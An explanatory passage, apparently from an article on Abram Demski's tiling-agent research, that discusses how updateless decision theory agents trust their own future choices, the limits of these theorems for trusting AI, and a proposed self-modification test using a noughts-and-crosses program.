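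The comparison with the earlier workarounds partly supports him. The UDT agent doesn't need an unexplained number κ or a belief that ZF is inconsistent. It can also make a false assumption about its own judgement and lose only a little utility, whereas a theory that includes a schema for its own soundness is inconsistent.

But it is still difficult to trust choices one can't foresee. Demski describes tiling results as very theoretical, and *Abram Demski*, his page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. All these theorems concern an agent's trust in itself, which is the simplest case and already difficult. Demski expects that even a full solution for logical inductors would mainly help AI systems whose values are already completely specified. People deciding whether to trust an AI don't share its beliefs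 and often can't state their own values.

The theorems also assume that the agent follows a known decision rule. In the same discussion, a researcher suggested studying systems whose learning procedure stays fixed while the learned program becomes very powerful, since such systems might be easier to reason about. Demski replied that if people don't know what algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He added that results about what such a system converges to don't help much, because convergence takes too long in any interesting case.

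Keeping a design is also different from improving it. A UDT 1.0 agent in Demski and colleagues' model always finds the action that is best by its own estimates, and the model cannot represent a faster or more accurate way of finding it. Another participant in the discussion proposed a small test of this case. One would take a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly, change its code slightly so that it plays worse but has the same objective, and let it modify itself. The altered program should choose to change itself back into the original, because the original is better at achieving their shared objective. To do so, it would have to recognise a better way of choosing while using a worse one.
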